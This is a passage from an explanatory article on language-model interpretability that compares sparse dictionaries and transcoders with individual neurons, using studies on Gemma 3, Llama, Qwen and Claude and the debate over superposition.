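Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Perhaps the model has more features than one dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different selection. If so, the share of features found in only one run should fall to zero as runs are added. With nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls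 to zero, though nine runs are too few to establish where the curve ends. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

Dictionaries trained with a ReLU and an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK dictionaries of the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries reduced it.

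### A dictionary for a model with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained TopK dictionaries on the resulting activations. A language model labelled a sample of the features, then used each label to judge whether the feature fired on the words marked in a passage. In the larger models, the scores on this test were often close to those for normally trained models.

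As a control, the researchers gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the readable features in a random network come from its consistent token vectors. Such a network normally receives the same vector whenever the word "harbour" appears, so a dictionary can learn a feature for that word even though the network has learned nothing about harbours.

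Heap and colleagues did find that the features differed in how widely their strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models this spread grew in later layers, but in the random ones most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The similar label scores therefore cast less doubt on features like the Golden Gate Bridge one, which fires on text in several languages and on photographs.

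### Two directions for every neuron

A neuron in GPT-2 reads its input along one direction. The newer models in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study use gated MLPs, in which each neuron reads along two, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$. If the readings are $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$, the neuron's activation is

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u$$

The function $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of the ReLU. It is close to zero when $g$ is well below zero and close to $g$ when $g$ is large, so a strongly active neuron computes roughly $g \times u$:

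| $g$ | $u$ | Activation (approx.) | Effect on the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | Adds the neuron's output direction |
| 3 | −3 | −9 | Subtracts it |
| −3 | 3 | 0 | Almost none |

The first two rows have different inputs and opposite outputs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. A large positive activation requires both readings to be large and positive, so the positive unit responds most strongly along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$. The negative unit requires a positive $g$ and a negative $u$, so it responds most strongly along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$. Each unit then has one input direction and one output direction, like a transcoder feature.

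They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both match the directions of the same neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Chance can't explain such matches, because in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, a random direction would typically have a similarity below 0.1 with even the closest of a layer's 20,480 units. In most of the transcoders, the features also fall into two fairly distinct groups, one that matches a neuron on both sides and one that doesn't.

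The activations match too, not just the weights. In a sample from Gemma 3 4B, how strongly a neuron activated predicted whether its matching feature fired, with a median AUROC of 0.977. But the feature typically fires only about a third as often as the neuron, so it behaves like a copy of the neuron with the weaker activations removed.

### Share of the dictionary and share of the activity

Google has released transcoders with about 262,000 features per layer for Gemma 3 models of several sizes, which makes the models easy to compare. Two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6, the results were:

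| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | As a share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The two columns differ so much because neuron features fire far more often than the others, about 18 times as often in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise in the first column to larger models having more neurons while the dictionary stays the same size. This explains only part of the rise, because the number of neurons in the layer roughly triples from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of neuron features grows more than sixfold. Many neurons in the largest model must therefore have several copies.

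These figures come from one layer of each model and use the looser threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, neuron features supplied more than half of the activity in seven of the 13 transcoders. The lowest share was 14%, for Qwen 3 1.7B. The share was usually lower in the first half of a model (12% in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 43% in the second half), but in two transcoders it was higher.

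The way a transcoder is trained affects the share of activity from neuron features at least as much as the model does. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In a set of TopK runs, neuron features made up 25% of the activity with 32,000 features and 13% with a million. In JumpReLU runs on the same layer, the figure was about 47%. The layer's neurons were the same each time, so none of these percentages measures how much of the layer's computation runs through single neurons.

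### Which features come back

The researchers also trained each of these transcoders twice from different random starts. A feature counted as recurring if the second run had one with a similarity above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. For the TopK runs they found:

| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
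| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recurred at every size. A transcoder about 30 times as wide had only a little over twice as many recurring features, barely more than the layer's 20,480 signed neurons.

Most of the other features seem to depend on where they started. In a TopK transcoder, their encoder directions ended training with a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, while neuron features kept almost no similarity to theirs. When the researchers started the encoder rows at the directions of neurons, 92% of the features ended with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The transcoder reached the same loss either way, so the loss leaves much of the dictionary undetermined.

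*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* concludes that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer, but the JumpReLU runs don't fit this well. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore recurred without matching any neuron, and the researchers don't explain them. Google's transcoders also use JumpReLU, so the TopK table may be a poor guide to them.

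### Comparing derivatives

A feature can recur because the training data and the loss favour it, even if the layer doesn't compute with it. In Olah's toy example, a transcoder learned to recognise a repeated list that the original layer didn't treat specially. He proposed comparing derivatives to catch such cases, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for Google's transcoders.

The Jacobian is the table of numbers that describes how a small change in each input would change each output. Suppose a layer passes two positive numbers through unchanged, and a transcoder imitates it with one feature that reads and writes along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. For the input $(1, 1)$ both give $(1, 1)$, but their Jacobians are

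$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the first number changes only the first output in the layer, but changes both outputs in the transcoder. The cosine similarity of the two tables is 0.71, although the outputs agree perfectly.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same figure, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, an equal number of the layer's strongest neurons matched the MLP better than the full transcoder did. These results are the best evidence that the other features help reproduce the layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. But they cover only small changes to the input, and the researchers didn't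 test whether larger interventions on these features have the predicted effects.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

If neurons are good units, a model should still work when each MLP layer keeps only its strongest few dozen and sets the rest to zero. Without any correction, this works badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the error in the layer's output was larger than it would have been from always guessing the average. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore trained a linear map for each layer, which takes the output $y$ of the remaining neurons and returns

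$$\hat{y} = W y + b$$

With this correction, the pruned neurons changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, across the models the researchers tested. The pruned neurons still had a much higher squared error in reconstructing the layer's output. The researchers conclude that transcoders capture some structure that does not affect the model's behaviour.

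The comparison favours neurons, because the linear maps were trained partly to lower the KL divergence and the transcoders had no such correction. A fairer test would add the same kind of map to a transcoder. In attribution graphs, which trace the causes of one output, the result also depended on the transcoder. Google's transcoders left less of the influence in unexplained error nodes than pruned neurons did, but TopK transcoders did not.

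### Why most of Claude's features matched no neuron

Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 that 82% of a random sample of Claude 3 Sonnet's features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron. The newer study measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The Claude dictionary describes the residual stream halfway through the model, which combines the output of many MLP and attention layers, so a feature there can represent something that no single neuron computed. A transcoder has to imitate one MLP layer, and copying that layer's neurons is an obvious way to do it. The Claude study also covered only neurons in the first half of the model, where the newer study usually found fewer neuron features.

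Templeton and colleagues counted every sampled feature equally, no matter how rarely it fired. By that method, 91% of the features in Google's transcoder for Gemma 3 4B aren't neuron features either, but those features account for only 36% of the activity.

Correlation is also a poor way to detect a feature that copies only a neuron's strongest activations. Suppose the neuron's activations follow a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The feature stays at zero until the neuron passes a high threshold, then rises in step with it. If the feature fires on 1% of tokens, its correlation with the neuron is only 0.30. The average feature in Claude's 1M dictionary fires on fewer than 0.03% of tokens, and at that rate the correlation would be about 0.08. Real activations may have heavier tails, which would raise these figures, and the pairs that Templeton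 and colleagues inspected by hand did have little in common. Still, a correlation below 0.3 doesn't rule out that a rare feature is such a copy.

The models differ too. Anthropic hasn't published Claude 3 Sonnet's architecture, and nobody has applied the newer test to it.

### Dallas again, without a dictionary

Circuits made of neurons need no second network and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues used them to repeat the Dallas experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method picked out 257 neurons that mattered for the answer "Austin". The researchers chose 23 of these that had especially meaningful automatic descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including Dallas, Texas and "say a capital".

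Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Of the six groups, only the one for the general idea of a state failed to change the model's top answer. For most of 50 questions of this type, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. These results match those from Haiku, even though both the model and the units were different. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons by reading their descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

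An arithmetic circuit shows how neuron features and the remaining features can work together. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a public transcoder that write to the same part of the layer's output. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched the neurons' output directions lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The 24 seem to carry some of the same information as a backup, since accuracy fell much further when they were removed together with the 63, although the researchers regard them as artefacts of training.

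Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its MLP layers consist of many small MLPs, only a few of which run on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these MLPs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this fairly easy, as it did in the tests of feature labels. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is harder to do with a wrong description.

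### Phrases, early layers and weak activations

Dictionaries did clearly better than neurons on two-word phrases such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 of these and looked in the first six layers for the single unit that best distinguished each phrase from text containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the passage that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, the passage contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons.

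The neurons carried the information, but only in combination. In the first layer, one neuron identified a phrase with an average AUROC of 0.89, and eight neurons together reached 0.99, about the same as a single transcoder feature. One would expect this if the model represents each rare phrase across several neurons and the transcoder combines their signals into one feature.

The advantage depends on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, a nested Matryoshka transcoder found the phrase in 21.7% of cases and an ordinary TopK one in 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons. The advantage may also shrink in mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B, the best neuron matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases. Transcoders had no advantage for broader concepts, even in ordinary models. On the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used, the best single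 neuron did better on average than the best single transcoder feature in every model tested.

Neurons are also less useful in early layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at least 38% of the features in the last third of every model's layers, but at most a third of those in the first third. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic and that transcoders may have an advantage for studying early layers or very specific concepts.

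Neurons also become harder to interpret when they are only weakly active. In one test, a language model saw ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further passage belonged to. It did about as well for neurons as for transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but its scores fell noticeably further for neurons when they came from the whole range. Studying only a neuron's strongest activations avoids this problem but leaves out part of what the neuron does.

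### The dispute over superposition

Dictionaries became popular partly because superposition seemed to make single neurons unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for this. He works at Goodfire and worked on its neuron paper, so the essay isn't independent of that paper. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

Cammarata first challenges an example that he and Chris Olah found in an image-recognition network in 2019, where a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. The usual interpretation was that the network stored the car signal in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses this combination. He also reports that nearly all the neurons in the network's last layer became easy to interpret after changes to its architecture, with its size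 and training data unchanged.

For language models, Cammarata proposes that a neuron with apparently unrelated triggers has often grown step by step from one meaning. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of signed neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in the small model of Bricken and colleagues had scored zero. Cammarata stresses that his percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. Tigges and colleagues make the more limited claim that most neurons have one dominant function, and accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

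Shabalin and Piotrowski found a case that looks more like superposition. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One fires on "red" and "transparent", another on colours in general, and the third on words that sound like "red", such as "Teddy". One of their transcoders had features whose strongest activations were only on "red". The decoder directions of these features were close to weighted sums of a few neurons, including these three. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that a transcoder can separate real mixtures, though they are unsure whether the model uses the separated features.

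They also trained narrower MLPs to imitate one of Gemma's layers, which has 10,240 neurons. In an MLP with 2,560 neurons, about 9% of the original neurons had a close counterpart. Another 7% had no close counterpart, but several of the new neurons together pushed the output in the right direction when the original neuron would have been strongly active. Cammarata reports that in his image networks, a shortage of neurons instead led each neuron to represent a broader concept. But the narrow MLPs were trained to copy a larger layer, so a model trained on text might use the same number of neurons differently.

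Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the neurons' output directions would still overlap in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Researchers can trace each contribution to its source by recording the neurons, but they can't do so from the stream's vector alone. The Golden Gate Bridge dictionary decomposes that vector.
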